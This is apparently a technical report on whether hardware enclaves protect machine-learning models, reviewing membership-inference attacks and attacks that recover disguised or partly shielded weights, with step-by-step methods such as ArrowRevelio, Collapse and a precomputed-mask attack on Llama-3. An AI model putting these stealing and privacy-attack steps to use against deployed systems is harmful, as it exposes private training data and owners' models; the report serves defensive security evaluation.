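If a word has a probability of 20%, an estimate from 10,000 samples is typically within 0.4 percentage points of the true value. Sampling takes many more queries than getting the full list of probabilities, and it reveals less because very unlikely words may never appear. Limiting repeated queries therefore reduces what a user can learn.

An attacker can also use the output text itself. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a method that infers a system prompt from several replies. The method assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic when a company, such as DeepSeek, publishes the weights of models it also offers as a service.

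A classifier that returns only a label reveals even less per query, about 3.3 bits if there are ten equally likely classes. But a customer can collect thousands of labels for inputs they choose and use them to copy the model or infer who was in the training data. An enclave can block everything except labels or text, but it can't reduce the information in the outputs it allows.

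## Does an enclave hide who was in the training data?

An enclave only partly hides who was in the training data. It can stop the host from reading a model's weights and gradients, which some membership attacks use. But the model's answers also depend on its training data, and they must leave the enclave. In several experiments, attackers could tell members of the training data from non-members well above chance even when the whole model was shielded.

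### The membership game

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. In the version by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, it goes as follows:

1. A referee draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they pick a fresh record from the same population.
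3. The attacker receives the record, its correct label and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The attacker's advantage measures how much better they do:

advantage = 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1 = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags as members. An attacker who catches 70% of members and wrongly flags 30% of non-members has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An advantage of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

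Both kinds of record come from the same population, so the attacker can't learn anything about the coin flip from the record alone. Any advantage must come from the model. Some tests of language models draw the two kinds of record from different populations, which makes their scores very hard to interpret.

### Why overfitting gives members away

A model overfits when it performs better on its training data than on new data from the same source. The simplest membership attack exploits this directly. It guesses "member" if the model labels the record correctly and "non-member" if the model gets it wrong. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. Its accuracy is

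1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

The gap attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. If a model labels 99% of its training data correctly but only 79% of new data, the attack is right 60% of the time. The attacker needs only one predicted label per record from the model and no knowledge of how the model works. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage of this kind of attack equals the classifier's error on new data minus its error on training data, so a badly overfitted classifier always leaks membership.

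But a model can leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training algorithm that plants hidden extra examples, derived from the real ones with a secret key. The finished model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, but anyone with the key can nearly always tell correctly whether a record was in the training data. The team trained image classifiers this way with very little loss of accuracy. A hospital that lets another company's program train on its scans inside an enclave could not detect this by testing the model's accuracy. Someone would have to read the training code, and attestation could then confirm that the enclave runs that code.

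Ordinary models can also leak more than their overfitting suggests. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. All of them labelled their training data perfectly, but the CIFAR-10 models labelled 90% of new images correctly and the ImageNet model 65%. Although the ImageNet model overfitted more, training images were easier to identify for CIFAR-10 when the attacker tolerated very few false positives. Average overfitting does not reflect this risk because a few unusual records can affect a model far more than typical ones.

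### Gradients, confidence scores and labels

Membership attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can see.

An attacker with the weights can compute the gradients a record would produce in training. These tend to be small for records that were in the training data, because training has already adjusted the weights to fit them.

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can use its confidence scores to infer whether a record was in the training data. Models tend to give the correct class a higher score for records they trained on. To learn how high a score is suspicious, the attacker trains a shadow model, their own model built from similar data. Since they know which records went into it, they can train a classifier to tell those records from others, then use that classifier on the target model.

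An attacker who sees only labels can start with the gap attack. They can do better by altering a record slightly and checking whether the label changes, because a model's predictions tend to be more stable around records it trained on.

### DarkneTZ

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, used an enclave to prevent membership inference. They considered a model that a company sends to phones and similar devices, where the user or a hostile operating system can read everything outside Arm's TrustZone. Their development board had 16 MB of protected memory, enough for a model's last layers but often not for the whole model.

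The enclave shielded the last layers, which reveal the most about membership in the training data. Early layers learn features common to most images, such as colours, while late layers learn details more specific to the task and the training data.

To test this, the team used a strong white-box attack from 2019. For each record, the attacker collects the output of every visible layer, the final prediction, the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) and the gradients. Small neural networks summarise each of these, and another network combines the summaries to judge whether the record was in the training data. The attacker also had half of the model's real training data to train the attack on, far more than most attackers would have.

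DarkneTZ reports the attack's precision, which is the share of records it labeled as members that were in the training data. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results with the model's last layer in the enclave, using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Model | Attack precision without DarkneTZ | Attack precision with DarkneTZ | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
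|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84.7% | 51.1% | 97.0% | 43.9% |
| VGG-7 | 71.5% | 50.5% | 83.8% | 62.7% |
| ResNet | 88.3% | 50.6% | 99.6% | 72.4% |

Shielding the first layers instead made little difference. Three models trained on another data set, Tiny ImageNet, overfitted much less, and the attack's precision on them was only 54% to 57% even without protection.

Shielding the last layer added only about 3% to the processor time for a prediction. Filling the protected memory added about 10% during training, but it could make a single prediction take up to ten times as long, mainly because of the work needed to start the enclave.

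These results show that this attack depended heavily on the last layer, but not that the models stopped leaking membership. The team also tested an enclave that released the predicted class and its score, and precision again fell to about 50%. But AlexNet labelled 97.0% of its training images correctly and only 43.9% of new ones. The gap attack, which ignores every output except the predicted class, would therefore be right about 77% of the time, with a precision of about 69%. The sophisticated attack did much worse, so it must have failed to use information it had. Zhang and colleagues later re-tested DarkneTZ against a better-prepared attacker and also found that it leaked.

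### Larger layers and altered outputs on a Raspberry Pi

Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to fix two problems with DarkneTZ: its protected memory was too small for large layers, and it did little against attacks that use only the model's output.

They solved the memory problem by dividing the work within a layer. A convolutional layer, the main kind in image classifiers, applies small filters to a stack of feature maps and adds up the results. The enclave can do this for a few maps at a time and keep a running total, so it never has to hold the whole stack. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, they could then shield the last three layers of each model. They used CIFAR-100 to measure the accuracy of an attack on the gradients that remained visible.

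| Protection | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| DarkneTZ | 65.1% | 72.4% | 60.6% |
| Last three layers shielded | 59.2% | 66.9% | 49.7% |

Compared with no protection, the attack's accuracy fell by 28.8, 11.0 and 35.3 percentage points. It fell to the level of guessing only on ResNet-20. Shielding more than three layers did not improve protection further in these experiments. DarkneTZ also did poorly in this test, leaving the attack 11 to 22 points above chance.

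To hinder attacks on the output, Yang and colleagues used quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. They stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. For the last layer, they chose the rounding scale that made their own simulated membership attack least accurate while keeping the model's outputs close to the originals. This reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. They also encrypted the file that describes the model's architecture, because a shadow model works best when it has the same architecture as the target.

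The paper reports that these measures cut the accuracy of output-based attacks by 18.5 points for AlexNet, 13.4 for VGG-16 and 29.6 for ResNet-20. However, the attacker in each comparison knows the architecture before the defence is applied and guesses it wrongly afterwards. The full results also include an attacker who guesses correctly.

| Model | No protection, right architecture | Protected, wrong architecture | Protected, right architecture |
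|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 87.7% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| VGG-16 | 87.4% | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 64.8% | 88.9% |

When the attacker knew the model's architecture, quantisation reduced attack accuracy by 17.8 points for AlexNet but only 2.9 for VGG-16 and 5.5 for ResNet-20. Most of the protection reported for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 therefore depends on keeping the architecture secret.

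The architecture is a weak secret. Many products use well-known architectures, and an attacker can train shadow models with several of them. A similar architecture may be good enough, since an attack on an unprotected VGG-11 was 88.4% accurate with a VGG-16 shadow model, slightly better than with a VGG-11 shadow model. The enclave also decrypts the architecture file into memory shared with the ordinary application, where a hostile operating system could probably read it. A stronger test would assume that the attacker knows the architecture and rounds the shadow model's weights in the same way.

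### When the whole model is inside

Newer enclaves can hold entire models, so there is no need to choose which layers to protect. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, tested this with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, using Arm's simulator because no compatible hardware existed yet. They compared a white-box attack on an unprotected model with a black-box attack on the same model inside an enclave, and found that the enclave reduced the attacker's success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points.

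The shielded models still leaked a lot about who was in their training data. When the attacker had as much data as the model's developer, the attack succeeded between 68.9% and 85.8% of the time. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the enclave reduced the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 85.8%.

The average reduction is also less reliable than it looks. In two of the nine AlexNet comparisons, the attack on the shielded model scored exactly 50.0%, so it had apparently learned nothing. Those two results account for more than half of AlexNet's total reduction. In three of the 18 comparisons overall, the attacker did better against the shielded model than against the unprotected one, in one case by 10.6 points. An enclave cannot help an attacker in this way, because an attacker who can see the weights can ignore them. The white-box attack was probably too weak when the attacker had little data to train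 it on.

The main finding still agrees with the survey by Mo and colleagues, which concludes that most membership information escapes through a model's predictions.

An enclave can control the form of a model's predictions and how many each user gets. In the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, the developer can include a limit on the number of predictions in the software that attestation verifies, so the device's owner cannot remove the limit. How much these restrictions help depends on what an attacker can do with a few labels.

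### Attacks that use only labels

Labels can reveal nearly as much about membership as confidence scores. Consider a simple classifier that chooses between two classes by computing *w·x* + *b*, where *x* is the input and *w* and *b* are learned numbers. Its confidence in the first class is

σ(*w·x* + *b*)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The distance from *x* to the boundary between the two classes is

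|*w·x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Both depend on *x* only through *w·x* + *b*, so knowing the distance and the label is as good as knowing the confidence. An attacker can estimate the distance by finding out how much an input has to change before its label does.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this to work for neural networks too, because they behave roughly like simple classifiers close to any given input. They estimated the distance with repeated queries, and the attack did at least as well as a standard attack on confidence scores. A version that needed fewer queries, and only rotated or shifted the image slightly, also beat the gap attack. For data other than images, adding random noise over 10,000 queries came within four percentage points of the attack on confidence scores.

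The models overfitted heavily because their training sets were small, and the attacks weakened as the sets grew. The results show that labels are enough for an attack where confidence scores already leak membership, but they don't show that every classifier leaks this much.

The attacks also defeated defences that disguise the confidence scores. MemGuard, for example, adds carefully chosen noise to the scores but never changes the predicted class, so it had almost no effect on an attacker who looked only at the class. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that altering the scores was not a workable defence, and that label-only attacks sometimes did better than attacks on scores.

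A service could notice or block thousands of queries about slight variations of one record. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of queries to one. The attacker trains several substitute models on similar data and uses them to work out how much to alter an image so that a model not trained on it would mislabel it. The attacker then sends only the altered image to the target. If the target still gives the right label, the original was probably in its training data.

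On CIFAR-10, this attack reached a precision of 96.2%, while the best earlier label-only attack reached 71.4% and needed about 6,000 queries per image. Peng and colleagues chose the setting with the highest precision that still found more than 1% of the members, so at that setting the attack may miss most members. The attacker also needs a separate data set of the same kind and size as the target's. Even so, this result makes query limits much less useful, because a limit reduces how many people an attacker can check without making any single answer less reliable.

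Better protection has to come from how the model is trained. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only two methods meaningfully reduced the leakage, including for unusual records: training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Most of the scores so far are averages over many records. Two attacks with similar averages can pose very different threats.

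Suppose a hospital trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 100,000 patients in its region, and an attacker tests all 100,000 to find the members, the patients whose records were in the training data. A broad attack flags 60% of the members (600 people) and 40% of the non-members (39,600 people), so only 1.5% of the people it flags are members. A selective attack flags only 8.4% of the members (84 people) but just 0.1% of the non-members (99 people), so 46% of the people it flags are members.

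Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. The broad attack would score 60% on such a test, and the selective attack 54%. An evaluator who reported average accuracy would wrongly rank the broad attack higher.

Carlini and colleagues measured the selective attack's rates on CIFAR-10. They also examined a simple attack by Yeom and colleagues that calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. Its average accuracy was about 60%, but it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack worked well only for ruling out membership. It was always right that the 1% of images with the highest loss were not members, but among the 1% with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

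It failed because some images are easy. A model may be very confident about a clear photograph of a ship that it has never seen, and less confident about a strange one that it trained on. The attack by Carlini and colleagues, LiRA, adjusts for this. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it, and notes how confident each one is about the record. They fit a bell curve to each half and calculate

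Λ = *p*(target's confidence | trained with the record) / *p*(target's confidence | trained without it)

A large Λ means the target behaves like a model trained on the record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes this as now the usual measure of a model's privacy risk. According to the paper, the measure also fits European data-protection law, which asks whether somebody is "reasonably likely" to be able to single a person out.

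Research on enclaves has been slow to measure how well they protect the few people whom an attacker could identify with confidence. DarkneTZ reported precision and recall, and the Raspberry Pi and Arm studies reported average success rates. An enclave might protect these few people more than the averages suggest, or not at all.

### Large language models

Researchers still don't know how well an attacker can tell whether a particular document was in a large language model's training data. The methods that work best on small models take too much compute to use on large ones, and many of the tests that need less compute are flawed.

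LiRA used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, which would take about 26 hours to train one after another, at about six minutes each. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that the standard membership game is impractical for large language models, because estimating the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate would require training too many of them. Attacks that need less compute often skip the adjustment for how predictable each text is. They cannot reliably distinguish a predictable text that was not in the training data, such as a standard legal notice, from an unusual one that was, so most of them are better at ruling documents out than at identifying members.

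The tests are flawed because they draw members and non-members from different populations. Developers of large models rarely publish their training data, so a researcher may treat articles from before the model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. The two groups then differ in date and in the people and events they mention. A similar problem arises if the members are encyclopedia entries and the non-members are news reports. An attack can score well on such a test by recognising the date or topic, even if the model reveals nothing about membership.

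To check whether the texts alone reveal which of them were in the training data, the evaluator trains a classifier on them without querying the model. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and the attack 75%, the test provides no evidence that the model leaks. In a fair test, the classifier should do no better than chance.

Random selection avoids the problem. Carlini and colleagues divided a million sentences from Wikipedia at random and trained a small version of GPT-2 on half of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of the members, 14 times as many as guessing would. So language models can leak membership even when the test is fair. But this model was trained on its data 20 times over, while a large model may be trained on most of its text only once or a few times, which gives it less opportunity to memorise any one sentence.

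It is also unclear how much an enclave would help. In 2025, Abdollahi and colleagues ran small language models inside their simulated enclave but did not test them for membership inference. They noted that other researchers had questioned whether the published attacks would work under realistic conditions, and that no white-box attack on language models had consistently beaten black-box ones. If the weights don't help an attacker, hiding them doesn't protect against membership inference. White-box attacks on language models are still new, though, and better ones could make hiding the weights useful.

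Some researchers test instead whether a whole collection was in the training data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) includes such tests among current membership attacks. They can work even if the evidence from each document is very weak. Suppose an attack correctly classifies 51% of documents when chance would give 50%. That is too little to judge a single document by, but over 10,000 independent documents the typical random error in the average is only half a percentage point, so the difference would begin to stand out. A newspaper might detect the use of its archive this way, but it would need comparable articles that it knew the model had never seen.

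Companies that fine-tune a language model on private records can run a much better test than outsiders can. They can withhold a random share of the records before training, so that members and non-members differ only by chance. Fine-tuning also often takes little enough compute that they can repeat it to train a set of shadow models. They mainly need to withhold enough records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 withheld records allow ten false alarms, but 500 allow less than one, which is too few to measure the rate.

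## Why have designs that passed their authors' tests failed later ones?

Partial-shielding designs have often failed later tests because their developers assumed a less resourceful attacker than later researchers did. Those researchers started from public models, compared all the exposed weights with one another, or collected data over many requests. Their attacks use only the offloaded computation and the model's ordinary answers, without breaking into the enclave.

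### An attacker who starts from a public model

Developers usually download a public model already trained on a large general data set, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own private data. Because fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, an attacker can download the same public model and use it to fill in the parts of the developer's model that the enclave hides.

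Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker this advantage. They reviewed 15 partial-shielding designs, set aside five that did not fit their threat model, and sorted the other ten into five groups. They then attacked one design from each group:

- DarkneTZ puts the last layer in the enclave.
- Serdab puts the first four layers there.
- Magnitude shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values.
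- SOTER shields a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the weights of the others by secret numbers.
- ShadowNet keeps the nonlinear steps inside and scrambles the convolutional layers before sending them to the GPU.

The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker works out the model's architecture, downloads a public model with the same one, and copies the exposed weights into it.
2. They send the protected model a number of queries equal to less than 1% of its training data, and train their own model on the labels it returns. The result is called a surrogate, and it is the stolen copy.
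3. They run a record through the surrogate and use its confidence scores to judge whether the record was in the private training data.

The surrogate contains many of the protected model's own weights, so its confidence scores can reveal some of what the enclave withholds.

The team attacked three well-known image classifiers, each trained on four data sets. The table gives the average accuracy of each attack relative to the fully shielded baseline, and includes TEESlice, the team's own design.

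| Design | Model stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| TEESlice | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Whole model in the enclave | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different averages, such as 4.24 and 1.36 with no enclave, but the conclusion is the same. All five earlier designs were much closer to no protection than to full protection against model stealing. ShadowNet made no measurable difference on average, because the attacker could recover 95% of the scrambled weights using the public model.

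The results behind the averages vary widely. With no enclave, the copy of one classifier, VGG16, was 6.7 times as accurate as the baseline copy on CIFAR-100 but only twice as accurate on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. The baseline copy was already right 45% of the time on UTKFace, which left less room for improvement.

DarkneTZ shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. In its developers' tests, shielding one layer reduced a strong membership inference attack to about the level of guessing, but the attacker had no public model to stand in for that layer. Zhang and colleagues used a public model and inferred membership with 81.1% accuracy for a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.8% without an enclave.

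### How much of the model to shield

A developer could respond by moving more of the model into the enclave. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the arithmetic the enclave would have to do before each attack worked no better than it does against a fully shielded model.

To prevent model stealing, the designs usually had to shield almost all of the model's arithmetic. The averages for four of them ranged from 82% to 95%, leaving out ShadowNet, which has no setting to adjust. The amount needed was also hard to predict. With AlexNet, a design that shields the last layers had to cover 39% of the arithmetic for two of the data sets and 100% for the other two.

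Defending against membership inference took less shielding. Keeping the last layers inside the trusted environment worked with 3% to 24% of the arithmetic, depending on the model and data. This supports DarkneTZ's idea that late layers reveal the most about membership, though shielding only one layer was not enough. The amount of shielding other approaches needed varied widely. Shielding randomly chosen layers, for example, required 0.1% of the arithmetic for VGG16 on two data sets and 73% for ResNet18 on three.

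No single setting was both safe and efficient across models and data sets. A developer would have to repeat the attacks for every new model, and the chosen setting would be safe only against the attacks they had tried.

### Dividing the model before training it

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to developers training a model on private data before deciding which parts to shield. By then the private data has influenced every weight, so any part left outside the trusted execution environment will carry some of that influence.

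TEESlice splits the model before training it on private data, rather than after. The developer leaves a public model's weights unchanged, attaches small pieces called slices that carry information between nearby layers, and trains only the slices on private data. Starting with many slices, the developer repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest, as long as the model stays within 1% of its original accuracy. The enclave runs the remaining slices and the nonlinear steps, while the GPU runs the public model's heavy arithmetic on masked data.

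TEESlice did only about 5% of its arithmetic in the enclave on average, and accuracy hardly changed. On a desktop computer with SGX, it processed between 6 and 47 times as many images a second as a model running entirely in the enclave.

The membership score matched the baseline exactly, but the stealing score was still 1.23. The stolen copy was more accurate than the baseline copy in eight of the 12 cases and less accurate in four. The exposed weights are public, so they cannot reveal any private information. Part of the difference may come from the surrogates' architectures, since the attacker used a different one against TEESlice, and changing the architecture changed the score considerably. When the team gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

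The same approach suits language models that developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the public model unchanged and trains small adapters beside it. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to these models and again reports protection equal to full shielding.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that keeping every adapter in the enclave caused too much delay, because data had to move back and forth between the enclave and the GPU. Their system shields the adapters that matter most for model stealing and moves the rest to the GPU. Those exposed adapters were trained on private data, so the design again exposes private weights, and the argument that protects TEESlice does not apply to them. An evaluator would have to attack them, and a test of model stealing would not show whether they reveal which records were in the training data.

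### A baseline of exactly 50%

Membership inference against the fully shielded baseline succeeded 50.00% of the time in all 12 cases, the same as guessing. This is surprising because other researchers have inferred membership from fully shielded models. Abdollahi and colleagues, for example, succeeded 85.8% of the time against a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

The baseline is low because the attack is weak. The attacker starts with a public model that contains nothing about the private data, then trains it on a small number of labels. On CIFAR-100, the resulting copies labelled only 11% to 15% of new images correctly. Copies this inaccurate can reveal little about which individual images the original model trained on.

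The gap attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model labels a record correctly, would probably do better. In the stealing experiments, AlexNet labelled 56% of new CIFAR-100 images correctly. If it labelled 96% of its training images correctly, the gap attack would be right 70% of the time. The query limit wouldn't prevent the attack, which needs only one query per record. A limit of 1% of a 50,000-image training set would still let the attacker check 500 records.

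TEESlice's score of 1.00 therefore means only that its exposed weights did not help this particular attack. The labels may still reveal something about membership, and Zhang and colleagues state that they do not try to prevent this leakage.

A stronger baseline would also change the other scores. A sensible attacker could ignore DarkneTZ's exposed weights and use the gap attack, so DarkneTZ can't protect membership better than full shielding does. But it would appear to if the gap attack reached 70% against the fully shielded model, because DarkneTZ's score was 63% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. An evaluator should run several attacks on every system, including the baselines, and compare the best score for each.

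### Disguising a language model's weights

Companies that run language models on customers' devices often cannot rely on a GPU with a TEE. Li, Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that an NVIDIA H100 cost about $30,000, while a consumer card without a confidential mode cost less than $2,000. Many designs therefore obfuscate the weights before sending them to an ordinary GPU.

A common way to disguise a layer's weights is to shuffle and scale them. Each column of the weight matrix produces one of the layer's outputs. The enclave can put the columns in a secret order and multiply each by a secret number before sending them to the GPU. The GPU then returns the outputs in the wrong order and at the wrong scale, and the enclave corrects both with little computation.

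In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) defeated five designs based on such disguises. Their attack, ArrowMatch, treats each column as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its position, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning changes the direction only slightly, so each disguised arrow still points almost the same way as its counterpart in the public model.

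The attacker measures this with cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

which equals 1 when two arrows point the same way and is usually near 0 for unrelated arrows in a space this large. Matching each disguised column to the most similar public one reveals the shuffle. The attacker then estimates the lengths by training on labels from a limited number of queries.

In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues also used a public model to break earlier disguises. They reported a relative stealing accuracy of at least 3.37 for those disguises and 0.94 for their own design, LoRO, which adds a mask to every weight.

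The attackers in both papers used the same public knowledge as Zhang and colleagues. They also exploited a property, such as direction, that the disguise left unchanged.

### ArrowCloak and the direction its masks shared

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. For each private column *w*ᵢ, the enclave exposes

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret numbers and *v* is a secret mask, and then shuffles the columns. The same *v* masks every column in a layer, which keeps the enclave's work small. For an input *x*, the GPU returns

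*p*ᵢ(*x·w*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ(*x·v*)

The enclave calculates *x·v* once, subtracts the right multiple of it from each output and divides the result by *p*ᵢ. Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack was only slightly more successful than an attack on a fully shielded model.

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. In its standard form, an attacker sees a random matrix *A* and

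*b* = *As* + *e* (mod *q*)

and has to find the secret *s* despite the small random errors *e*.

In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* showed that this argument was wrong. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to resemble Learning with Errors, but the resemblance did not prove that ArrowCloak was as hard to break. They needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Their matrix was also not random, and both it and the errors depended on the same private weights.

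A failed proof does not show that a scheme is breakable, so the 2026 paper also presents an attack, ArrowRevelio, which exploits the shared mask. Suppose that every mask pushes its arrow north or south by a different amount. An attacker who works out which way north is can ignore the north-south part of every arrow and compare the rest. A column in BERT-base, one of the language models tested, typically has 768 dimensions, so ignoring one loses very little information.

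The attack works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the exposed columns vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. The masks are large and all lie along *v*, so this direction is almost exactly that of *v*.
2. Remove that direction from both the exposed columns and the public ones.
3. Match the remaining parts by cosine similarity, using each column exactly once.
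4. Estimate *p*ᵢ and the size of the mask for each pair, then undo the disguise.

The estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one in every layer the team checked. The attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns across six combinations of model and task. The three recovered classifiers gave the same answers as the originals for 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. Recovery was less exact for an image generator, whose pictures kept the main subject but differed in details. The attack sent no queries to the protected model and took about 12 seconds on BERT-base.

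The new attack required less knowledge than ArrowMatch, which needs labels. It succeeded because it analyzed the columns together. ArrowCloak hid the direction of each individual column, but the shared mask created a pattern across all of them.

An obvious repair is to use more mask directions. The team tested this on a BERT-base model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative.

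| Mask directions | Columns matched | Agreement with the original model | Enclave's arithmetic, relative to running the protected layers inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the recovered model agreed with the original about as often as a coin flip would. But the enclave then did as much arithmetic as if it had run the protected layers itself, so there was no reason to use a GPU. The low agreement may also overstate the protection, because an attacker who also trained the recovered model on some labels might do better.

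### One formula for seven disguises

By 2026, researchers had proposed many disguises and broken several of them one at a time. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed in September that seven of them were versions of the same thing. Each exposes a matrix of the form

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *W* holds the private weights. *S* is a sparse mask that changes only a few entries. *L* is a low-rank mask, whose columns all lie in a small number of directions. *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. LoRO uses only *L*, for example, and ArrowCloak uses *L*, *D* and Π.

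Any combination of these operations still fits the formula. Two successive shuffles are equivalent to one shuffle, and two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask with somewhat more directions. A developer who combines several weak operations may therefore gain much less protection than the number of steps suggests.

The operations also preserve the directions of the private columns well enough for an attacker to match them to a public model. Scaling and shuffling never mix one column with another, a sparse mask leaves most entries unchanged, and a low-rank mask leaves most directions unchanged.

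Several designs regularly replace the secret numbers that disguise their private weights, so that an attacker cannot study one disguise for long. But each replacement shows the attacker the same weights in a new disguise. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, exploits this precaution by comparing the disguised versions.

Suppose the attacker picks 32 columns from each of two disguised versions, and each version's mask has two directions. If both selections contain the same 32 private columns, the 64 exposed columns span only 36 dimensions, 32 from the private columns and two from each mask. Each private column in the second selection that is missing from the first adds another dimension. The attacker can therefore swap columns until the count falls to 36, without knowing any of the secrets. By repeating this test, the attacker can align all the columns.

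With four aligned versions, the attacker can calculate and subtract the low-rank masks. The attacker then matches the columns to the public model by direction, replaces the entries that a sparse mask appears to have changed, and trains the result on a small amount of labelled data.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on ten combinations of model and task, using the weight disguise from each of five published designs and another that combined all four operations. The stolen models were 90.0% to 90.6% accurate on average. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same labelled data reached 62.5%.

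Collapse averaged 1.45 on the relative scale, close to the maximum of 1.46 that the undisguised weights could give. These scores are lower than the scores of around 4 in the earlier benchmark only because the baseline attacker did much better here. Collapse also scored 1.45 against LoRO's masking, which had scored 0.94 in its developers' own test.

The results come from a single run of each experiment and cover only the disguise applied to the weights, not other protections a complete system might include. Still, the scores were so close to the maximum for all six disguises that chance is an unlikely explanation.

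### Masks built from a short list

All of these attacks on disguised weights need a public model that resembles the private one, so a model trained from scratch might be safe from them. In February 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* described an attack that needs no public model.

The attack targets the masks that an enclave adds to data rather than to weights. A fresh random mask *r* for every request would defeat it, but the enclave would then have to calculate *rW* to remove each mask's effect, which takes as much work as the multiplication the GPU is supposed to take over. On real SGX hardware, fresh masks delayed the first token from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3 by 187 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for another method.

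The faster method uses a short list of masks, say ten, prepared in advance and stored with the result of multiplying each by *W*. For every request, the enclave adds up random multiples of the ten masks to make a new one. It can add up the stored results using the same multipliers, so it never has to multiply the new mask by *W*. Each new mask looks random, and the enclave almost never produces the same one twice.

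However, all the combined masks lie within the same ten dimensions of a space that has 14,336. The attack on a design that shuffles its weights has two steps:

1. The host gives the enclave a vector of zeros to mask. What comes back is pure mask. After slightly more than ten such queries, the host knows all ten dimensions and can filter them out of anything the enclave sends.
2. The host submits a vector with a one in the first position and zeros elsewhere, filters out the mask, and sees where the enclave's secret shuffle has moved the one. It repeats this for every position.

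The attack failed completely with fewer than ten queries in the first step but succeeded every time with ten. Recovering one layer's shuffle took about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model and 101 minutes for a 405-billion-weight model. The reconstructed 8-billion-weight model got the same score as the original on a mathematics test and could run without an enclave.

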